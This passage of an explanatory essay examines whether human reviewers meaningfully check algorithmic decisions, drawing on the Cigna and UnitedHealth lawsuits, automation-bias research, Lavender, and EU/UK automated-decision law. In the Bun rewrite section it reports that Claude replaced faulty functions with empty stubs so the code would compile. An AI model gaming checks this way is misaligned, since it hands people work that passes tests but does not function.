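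Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other members of Cigna-administered health plans sued in July 2023. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A court deciding whether a complaint states a valid claim assumes that the alleged facts are true, so Judge Dale Drozd made no finding about how long Cigna's doctors spent on reviews.

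The plaintiffs said their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors used the system and signed off the refusals. The judge held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. He allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duties as an administrator of employee benefits. He also allowed one under California's unfair competition law, based on a state rule that only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that the doctors, at an average of 1.2 seconds per case, allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

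The District Court ruled for Cigna on the rest. It dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits because none had identified the plan terms that covered the treatment. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung, also lost their other claims because Cigna had produced a sworn statement that PxDx never handled their bills, and they had no evidence to the contrary. A fourth lost the California claim by waiting too long to bring it. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, but they proceeded with the remaining claims instead.

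In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna said its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. It argued that policies based on medical research allow quick review, and that the reasons for refusing claims vary too much for a class action. The plaintiffs replied that a single practice affected everyone.

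By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026), submitted that month, proposed 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a class and March 2027 for their final brief on it. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, so the accuracy of the 1.2-second figure remains a matter for trial. The 2025 ruling set no minimum review time. A similar case, Snyder v. The Cigna Group, is under way in Connecticut.

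### What hurry does to a reviewer

Experiments are useful for studying paces at which review is possible but rushed. In "Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids" (2022), the psychologists Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone and others had an automated aid. When the aid gave its advice before people looked at the image, less time reduced accuracy both with and without the aid. When the advice came after they had inspected the image, less time reduced accuracy only for those working alone. Still, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

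The order of work can therefore protect a hurried reviewer to some extent, which supports the earlier evidence for deciding before seeing the output. But people in the experiment glanced at pictures for seconds, which is a different task from reading a medical record.

Time pressure does not always make automation bias more frequent. Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to make the same kind of tumour-cell estimate as in *Stuck on Suggestions*, sometimes with a time limit. The experts abandoned correct answers for wrong AI advice about as often with the limit as without it. The limit seemed to make the consequences worse, because experts who followed bad advice under pressure relied on it more heavily. An organisation that counted only how often its reviewers changed their minds would miss that effect.

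### Watching for errors that rarely come

Attention fades even when people have enough time for each item. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. In his experiments, people watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double jump. Their detection rate fell by 10 to 15 per cent within about half an hour. Case files are more varied than a blank dial, so a nurse reviewing them may stay attentive for longer. But employers may underestimate how closely confirming one similar refusal after another resembles Mackworth's task.

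People find it harder to monitor an automated system when they have other work to do. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave people a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system ran the engines. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it switched between high and low reliability. Those whose only task was to watch the engines detected failures well. If an insurer has its nurse answer the telephone between cases, the calls may therefore reduce the nurse's attention to the cases as well as the time available for them.

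Errors are also harder to find when they are rare. In "Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches" (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for weapons and tools in simulated luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when only one bag in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and require stronger evidence before they report a target. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff later found that much of the effect disappeared in a similar task if people could correct their last answer, which suggests that some misses were hasty key presses. Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that this option did not solve the problem in harder searches, so an undo button, though easy to add, is only a partial remedy.

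The effect also appears at work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an American breast screening service over nine months. Well under 1 per cent of the women such services screen have cancer. With no change in their training, radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers during normal work and 12 per cent when they read the same images in a session in which half the cases had cancer.

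These findings explain how a more accurate system can leave errors that are harder to catch. In the earlier example, the system gets 5 per cent of its cases wrong and the reviewer catches 40 per cent of those errors. At five minutes per case, she finds one error in every 50 cases, or about one every four hours. If the developer cuts the error rate to 0.1 per cent and her detection rate stays the same, she finds one in every 2,500 cases, which takes more than five weeks of full-time reading. Her detection rate will probably fall too, because rare errors are easier to miss and a long run of success builds trust. The remaining errors may also be the least obvious, since developers tend to fix glaring failures first.

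The better system still makes far fewer mistakes overall, but the organisation has less reason to rely on a person reading everything as its main safeguard.

### Twenty seconds for a target

The same pressures appear in war. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI-based system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

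The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred targets by hand and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without independently checking the intelligence behind them.

The Israeli military denied this account, saying it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the conditions in international law and military directives.

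If the officers' account is right, what they checked mattered as much as how long they spent checking. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that the system marked a woman, but not that it marked a man who shares a militant's name or has inherited his phone. Officers could have done this check perfectly and still missed most of the errors.

### A million lines in eleven days

Programmers who work with AI also get more output than they have time to read, and some no longer try to read it all. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had Anthropic's Claude translate Bun from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that porting the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

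The change added just over a million lines. An engineer who read 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to go through them once. At its peak Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, as fast as 156 such engineers could read.

Sumner instead relied on several automated checks. Rust's compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, rejects many memory mistakes that Zig allows. It reported about 16,000 errors for Claude to work through. Bun already had a large test suite in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one platform they made nearly 1.4 million checks. At least two further copies of Claude reviewed each change, without seeing its author's reasoning and with instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught, for example, code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice.

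Sumner still read a good deal of the code, comparing the old and new versions side by side. He spent much of his effort confirming that the tests were really running and that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions that had produced it. At one point Claude took "get it to compile" as permission to replace faulty functions with empty ones that compiled but did nothing.

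All the tests passed before Sumner merged the new code, yet it contained 19 regressions (features that used to work and no longer did), which people have since found and fixed. In one, a necessary step was inside a command that Rust removes from the finished product, so the program worked in the developers' version but failed in the users'. Another lowered the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects reached. Tests miss conditions that nobody thought to include, and AI reviewers may miss the same errors as the author, especially when both are the same model.

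The Bun rewrite also had advantages that most decisions about people lack. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, says that the method needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Bun's old version also supplied a right answer for almost every test, but there is no earlier program to supply the right answer about whether a stroke patient will manage at home.

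### When more time is not enough

Reviewers need enough time to do their job, but having it does not guarantee that they will do it well. Planted errors misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial even though they had more than twelve minutes for each case. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. ProPublica reports that a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An outside doctor then read the record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had more information than a pair of codes, but more time to read it would not have corrected the rule the doctor applied.

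An organisation therefore needs to know what kind of errors it has before hiring, and it can find out quickly by sampling. Reading 1,000 of Cigna's 300,000 refusals for fifteen minutes each would take 250 hours, less than one doctor works in two months. If 50 proved wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3.6 to 6.4 per cent, which implies about 15,000 wrong refusals in total.

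The sample itself would correct only 50 of the mistaken refusals. It would do much more if many had the same cause, such as a diagnosis missing from the list, because Cigna could add the diagnosis and reopen every refusal it had affected. A small sample would then do more good than 78 doctors who sign off each case separately and never discuss what they find. Sampling helps less when each mistake depends on some fact about one patient. It can also serve as an excuse, as it did in the officers' account of Lavender, where knowing the error rate didn't help the people wrongly marked.

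Automated tests suit errors that someone can describe in advance. The invented insurer could use software to check whether every physiotherapist's note in a record also appears in the summary, and to hold back the refusal if one is missing. The check would run on every case, unaffected by fatigue, and would have caught the omission that hurt the stroke patient. It would not determine whether the note justified three weeks of rehabilitation.

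The insurer needs a person to make that judgement, though perhaps not for every case. Suppose only patients who live alone needed a full review, and they made up three of the fifteen cases an hour. Three 15-minute reviews and twelve three-minute checks would take 81 minutes, so the insurer would need 1.35 nurses instead of 3.75. It could use some of the time saved to review the hard cases more slowly.

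If even that is too many, the remaining choice is to send fewer cases for review. One nurse who takes fifteen minutes per case can review four an hour, or about three if the insurer wants to avoid long waits. The insurer could approve the rest, as Cigna did with nerve tests before 2014, or make them wait. Waiting is a poor option for a stroke patient who needs a bed now. It works better where delay does little harm and a mistake is hard to reverse, as with new software. Sumner merged the Rust version of Bun in May but held back its formal release during further automated testing for faults. The delay did not protect everyone, because Anthropic had already built the new version into its coding tool, Claude Code. Willison (2026) found in July that the new version was running on what appeared to be millions of devices.

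## Targets, pay and penalties tied to what the system says

A reviewer with enough time may suspect that the system is wrong and still accept its output, because overriding it would cost her something. A simple model of her choice is that she overrides when

p × m > c

A decision-maker overrides the system's output when pm > c, where p is how likely she thinks it is that the output is wrong, m is how much an uncorrected error matters to her, and c is how much she personally loses by overriding, whether in effort, pay or standing. She therefore acts only when an error seems more likely than c/m.

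Suppose an uncorrected error matters 100 points to the insurer's nurse. The table shows how her employer's rules would move her threshold.

| What the insurer does | Effect in the model | She overrides if she puts the chance of error above |
|---|---|---|
| Makes overriding easy | c is 10 | 10% |
| Requires written reasons and a signature | c rises to 30 | 30% |
| Also marks her down for disagreeing with the model | c rises to 70 | 70% |
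| Doubles that mark-down | c rises to 110 | She never overrides |
| Makes overriding easy, but blames her for overrides that prove wrong | c is 10, plus 50 × (1 − p) | 40% |
| Blames her equally for wrong outputs she accepts | m also rises to 150 | 30% |

In the fourth row, she would accept an output she knew was wrong. In the last two rows, she loses 50 points if she is blamed. She expects to be blamed for an override only if the model was right, so the table multiplies that loss by 1 − p.

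The pace of work and how easily a decision can be reviewed mainly affect the nurse's estimate of the chance that the system is wrong. If she reads only the summary, she might put that chance at 5 per cent for every patient and accept every refusal, even if overriding were easy. Reading the physiotherapist's note might raise her estimate to 60 per cent. She would then override despite having to fill in a form and sign it, but not if the insurer also marked her down for disagreeing.

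The model also predicts that the more reviewers stand to lose by overriding the system, the more they will reserve overrides for its clearest mistakes. Overrides then become rarer, and a larger share of them prove right. A manager who saw that 95 per cent of overrides were justified might conclude that review was working well, but staff could equally be letting most errors through.

Some deterrent to overriding the system can be useful. If a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a needless stay, the nurse should override a refusal only when she thinks the chance that it is wrong is above 25 per cent. If her threshold were 10 per cent, she would overturn too many sound refusals. Real reviewers don't calculate this way, but an organisation can at least ask which part of the calculation each of its rules changes, and in which direction.

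### The 1 per cent target

UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, set its staff a target based on an algorithm's predictions, according to internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT. The target concerned Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled Americans. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, NaviHealth, manages these patients' nursing-home stays after they leave hospital. Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need by comparing her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients.

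A NaviHealth case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, runs the tool and gathers the patient's records. In 2022 the company's goal for case managers was to keep stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days. For 2023 it cut the allowance to less than 1 per cent. Ross and Herman describe a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, for whom the tool predicted a stay of 17 days, so a 1 per cent allowance would be about four hours.

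The goal applied to a case manager's patients as a group. The document specified a variance of "<1% overall", so if the tool predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their stays could add up to just under 101 days. A case manager could give one patient an extra week if others went home early. Patients did not each have to leave within four hours of the predicted time.

The total still put patients in competition with one another. The man with the broken shoulder was one of 27 patients on his case manager's list. If all 27 had 17-day predictions, their combined allowance would be about four and a half days. In another case that Ross and Herman report, the tool predicted a stay of 13.2 days for a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days past that. Keeping her for those extra days would have used more than three times that allowance, and other patients would have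 had to leave early to make up the difference. The 2023 figure also included "short stays", among them patients who quickly went back to hospital, so a patient who deteriorated and was readmitted could improve her case manager's number.

Case managers can also miss the target through bad luck. Suppose, for illustration, that the predictions are right on average but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. The total for 27 patients would then have a standard deviation of about 42 days, and a case manager who gave every patient exactly the care needed would still miss the target about 46 per cent of the time. Across many thousands of patients the luck would average out, and the company could treat a persistent gap as evidence about its predictions or its care.

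It therefore matters whether the company measured the target across the whole company or for each case manager. A NaviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson said that if a case manager missed it, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons, and that they would not apply it to an individual patient's care. But the target appeared in a document listing a case manager's own performance goals, and a staff presentation showed monthly results against it. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said her managers held her to it personally. The company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late filing on her caseload. The reporters interviewed three former employees for the article on the target, too few to show how managers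 across the company behaved, but the documents support their account that the target existed.

UnitedHealth says it is false that NaviHealth uses nH Predict to deny care or rewards employees for using it that way. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool as a planning aid that helps staff arrange home care or safety equipment in time. Case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, may approve care but not deny it. If they cannot establish that a stay is medically necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, a doctor who applies Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool. NaviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

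This division of labour rebuts the charge that software issues the refusals, but the coordinators' target can still harm patients. A coordinator can settle a case by approving more days or refer it to a doctor, who may refuse them. A target that discourages approval will therefore lead coordinators to refer more cases, even if each doctor decides independently. Coordinators also use the tool to help set review dates, so it influences when the question of ending payment comes up.

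Accounts differ on how independently the doctors decided. In 2021 employees complained that a doctor kept overturning their recommendations to continue care, including for patients on intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", according to messages Ross and Herman saw. A senior manager told the reporters that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its doctors to read every document.

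### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealth, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families are suing on behalf of everyone in the same position. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used an algorithm, nH Predict, in place of doctors, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the algorithm's predictions.

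In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let two of the seven claims continue, one for breach of the insurance contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies into it. UnitedHealth said in its policy documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care, and a court can compare that promise with what happened without setting its own standards for Medicare plans. The judge dismissed the other five claims, including negligence and unfair competition, because federal Medicare law overrides state law on those matters.

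The judge also excused the patients from completing Medicare's four levels of appeal before suing. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got near the final level, so that nobody could complete the process. As in the Cigna case, he had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true.

Whether a 1 per cent target is reasonable is not at issue in the surviving claims, but the target may still be evidence. UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance measures could not show what doctors relied on. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins disagreed in the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March. She required the company to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. She wrote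 that changes in incentives after the company adopted the tool were directly relevant.

The order also requires UnitedHealth to disclose its policies and training since 2017, its analyses of nH Predict, the savings it expected from buying NaviHealth, and the work and membership of its internal AI review board. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, reports that the plaintiffs won all or part of what they asked for in six of seven categories. The judge denied them the tool's source code, data and medical guidelines, which she considered irrelevant to a contract claim. She left the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage for later.

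She also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests a link, but UnitedHealth Group points out that the investigators examined several other tools, so the rise cannot be attributed to nH Predict alone.

UnitedHealth had until 30 March to produce the documents. Hilton reported a first extension in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*, and the court allowed another in its *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent the whole class, and both sides until 11 March 2027 to finish gathering facts. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

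In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which can stop customers from challenging prices filed with a regulator. The defence matters because the patients want compensation for premiums they say were too high for the service they received. The patients replied in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company had known about this theory since 2023 and was raising the defence too late.

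### Why "90 per cent" is not an error rate

The complaint opens by alleging that nH Predict has a known "90% error rate", a figure that many news reports and social media posts have repeated. The plaintiffs later explain that they base it on their belief that more than 90 per cent of denials are reversed when patients challenge them through internal appeals or before a judge. Potter (2026) makes the same point in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, although he is a prominent critic of the insurance industry.

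The share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to how many unappealed denials were wrong. Potter reports that patients and doctors appealed about 12 per cent of Medicare Advantage prior-authorisation denials in 2023, and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. For every 1,000 denials, that means about 120 appeals and at least 96 reversals. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal was rightly refused, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 96 to 976, depending on how many of the 880 unappealed denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true share of wrong denials below the success rate, but many very sick people with strong cases never appeal.

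The complaint also says that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. That figure comes from a study of a different market, the plans people buy under the Affordable Care Act.

Even a reliable count of wrong denials would measure the whole process, including the coordinator and the doctor, not just the tool. An error rate for the tool would also have to cover the patients whose care the insurer approved. Since nH Predict estimates days of care, the natural measure of its accuracy is how far its estimates are from the days patients need. The target makes this hard to observe. If staff work to end stays on the predicted date, patients will leave near that date and the predictions will look accurate. If those shortened stays entered the database, later predictions would become shorter too. Ross and Herman found no published study of how well the tool performs.

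### A share of what Medicare does not spend

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR, for "Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction". The pilot introduces prior authorisation for selected treatments in traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Traditional Medicare had seldom required it. According to Potter, there were fewer than 400,000 requests in traditional Medicare in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage.

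Private technology companies use AI to help review the requests, and CMS pays them a share of the spending they prevent. Suppose the share is 15 per cent and a doctor requests a $20,000 nerve-stimulator implant. If the company refuses the request and the patient never gets the implant, the company earns $3,000, whether the implant was useless or necessary. The incentive therefore applies to the company that sets the reviewers' working conditions, whatever it pays them.

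CMS lists several safeguards. Only a licensed clinician can decide that a request fails Medicare's coverage rules, which have not changed. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician. The agency audits vendors' decisions and adjusts their payments for the quality of their work. It excludes emergency care and other services that would be dangerous to delay from the programme. Doctors may also skip prior authorisation and have the vendor review the claim after treatment, before Medicare pays.

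Critics, including doctors' groups and members of Congress from both parties, object that a vendor paid a share of the savings has a reason to refuse requests, and that delays and paperwork will make some patients give up. The safeguards partly address this, because if a doctor resubmits a request and Medicare pays, there is no averted spending to share. But if nobody contests a wrong refusal, the vendor loses nothing unless an auditor finds it, so how well the safeguards work depends on how many uncontested refusals CMS checks.

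The agency also has a real problem to solve with one of the services it selected, skin substitutes, which doctors apply to slow-healing wounds. Medicare's spending on them rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, far faster than any plausible growth in wounds. Doctors who profit from each product they apply have their own financial incentive. Lower spending under WISeR would not by itself show whether refusals were right, because right and wrong refusals both reduce it. To find out, CMS would need independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody resubmitted.

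### When disagreeing takes a form, or annoys the boss

An organisation can discourage overrides without paying bonuses. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. People in the third profile, whom the system rated as furthest from work, could get very little help. A counsellor could change the profile, and the labour ministry presented this as a human check on the software.

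Counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz studied the scheme for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. They reported that counsellors had little time to consider cases, feared trouble with their superiors and assumed the computer was objective. Some managers discouraged changes outright. In the model, lack of time and trust in the computer keep p low, while a manager's disapproval raises c.

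A low override rate could also mean that the profiles were mostly right, but the counsellors' explanations make that less likely here. The rate may also miss some disagreement, because a counsellor who wanted a different result could have recorded an answer differently during the interview, which would not have counted as an override. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the government had set out the data it collected in a regulation instead of a statute, not because counsellors rarely overrode the profiles. The government ended the scheme the following year.

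The British Home Office's tool Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases recommends which migrants' cases officials should act on. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained and publicised in 2024 reportedly show that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it, which made rejecting one more work. The Home Office said that the tool helps staff to prioritise work and that a person reviews every recommendation.

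The requirement has a sensible purpose, since written reasons can show the department where its tool goes wrong. But it makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing, and in the earlier experiment with 2,784 people, that left more wrong suggestions uncorrected. The department also has no record of why officials agreed. Asking for a short reason in a random tenth of acceptances would provide one, and officials could no longer be sure of avoiding the form by agreeing.

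### Loyalty to the employer

Reviewers may side with their employer even when nobody penalises them for disagreeing. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received advice from a generic system that discriminated, and others from one the researchers had programmed to be fair.

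In this experiment, professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Correcting the software helped applicants more than their oversight did, because decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias. The professionals' own prejudices still affected those decisions.

In later interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override. This evidence is weaker than the experiment, because volunteers were describing their own motives and the researchers did not vary how loyal they felt. Still, it suggests that m, the importance of an error to the reviewer, depends partly on what she thinks her employer wants. A bank that allows overrides without penalty but never mentions discrimination may still get few of them from a loan officer who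 believes her job is to protect its profits. Telling her plainly that a discriminatory refusal is an error, and counting it as one, would change that belief.

### Good and bad targets

Organisations have good reasons to limit their employees' discretion. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurer whose underwriters priced the same risks independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent. A customer's premium therefore depended heavily on which underwriter handled the file. Patients are treated just as arbitrarily if one case manager approves 15 days of care and another approves 30 for people with identical needs.

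Overrides can also make decisions worse. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that gave managers applicants' job test results but let them hire whom they liked. The managers who most often went against the test hired people who left sooner. For a company that wants employees to stay, this is evidence for limiting how often managers can overrule the test.

Waste is another reason. Ross and Herman acknowledge that nursing homes profited for decades from keeping Medicare patients longer than necessary, and most patients would rather be at home. One former NaviHealth coordinator supported the algorithm for that reason. Several others found it useful for understanding patients' needs and objected only to the way managers applied it.

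These arguments support measuring how much reviewers differ on the same case, or how their decisions turn out. They give much less support to measuring agreement with the system, which is a good substitute only where the organisation has shown that the system is usually right and that overrides usually make outcomes worse. Hoffman and colleagues had outcome data, because they knew how long each new employee stayed in the job. NaviHealth's target compared patients' stays with a prediction, and a stay that ended because payment stopped is weak evidence of how long the patient needed.

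An organisation can test a proposed target by imagining a reviewer who is clearly right to override the system. If her score falls, the target penalises correct overrides, whatever its purpose. The case manager whose patient needed 16 more days of intravenous medicine would fail the 1 per cent target unless other patients left early. She would pass if the company excluded justified extensions from the count, or if it compared her decisions with those of independent doctors who read the same records. The company would also have to count the patients she sent home too soon, or she could score well by always following the system.

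Checking individuals this way takes a lot of doctors' time. NaviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators working on continuing stays. If two doctors each spent 15 minutes on every case, checking 20 cases per coordinator each month would take 15,000 hours, the full working time of about 94 doctors. A company-wide sample of 1,000 cases, like the one suggested for Cigna, would need only about three doctors, but managers could not use it to grade each coordinator. They could use coordinators' length-of-stay figures to decide whose cases to read next, without basing pay or dismissals on those figures.

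## When a human review counts as a human decision

Even if the invented insurer gave its nurse more time and stopped marking her down for disagreeing with the model, a patient could ask whether she had decided his case or only signed it. This matters legally because several laws put extra duties on an organisation when software decides alone. Review is effective if it reduces the number or severity of wrong decisions, and nominal if it exists on paper but cannot change outcomes. Both kinds can leave the same record of a nurse's name beside a refusal.

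### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a reviewer can reliably reduce risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The organisation that deploys the system controls much of what each of these conditions requires.

Causal power means that the reviewer can change what happens. She lacks it if she has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that nobody considers. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. A deployer must give the reviewer authority to change a decision,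 a working way to do it, and the chance to act before the decision takes effect. Sterz and colleagues do not count an option as a pseudo-option merely because it is unattractive. The nurse can override the model by filling in the form and getting a signature, so she has causal power even if she seldom uses it.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the case, the system and the possible remedies to recognise a risk and act on it, even if that knowledge is imperfect. The deployer must supply the evidence behind the output, time to read it, and training that includes examples of the system's mistakes. The nurse lacks this access for fourteen of every fifteen patients, because she has no time to open their records.

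A reviewer has self-control if she can choose a course of action and carry it through. She can lose it if she is exhausted, or if the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander, such as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles that almost never need help. To prevent this, the deployer must give her reasonable shifts, breaks and enough variety to hold her attention.

Fitting intentions are harder to supply. An employer cannot make a reviewer care about preventing harm, but it can avoid giving her conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. If the only way to correct it is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper, she cannot do both. Her employer would have to change her goals or have someone else check for unfairness.

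Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together are enough to make a person morally responsible. An employer that withholds the record from its nurse therefore weakens both her review and its own grounds for blaming her.

They leave open how much of each condition is enough, since that depends on the setting. The list is better for finding out why a review fails than for proving that one works, because a nurse with authority, evidence, a clear head and good motives could still overturn as many sound refusals as wrong ones.

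### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The word "solely" appears to let an organisation avoid these rules by adding a nominal reviewer.

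The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that loophole in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

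The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. They relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. They also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody invokes the right.

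The ruling does not set a threshold for "strongly". It also concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. An insurer that ran its own model and employed its own reviewer would both have the explanation for the score and make the decision, so the argument about a gap would be weaker, but the argument that the score settles the outcome in practice would apply just as well.

Article 22 remains in force, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, the package would have moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text no longer included the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member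 states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but talks on the final text must wait for the European Parliament to agree its own position.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*), also make automation easier. *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (Inside Privacy, 2026) quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as saying that they replace a prohibition that had exceptions with "a right of challenge with safeguards".

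The ICO published its draft interpretation on 31 March. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" is automated decision-making) lists five things a reviewer should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
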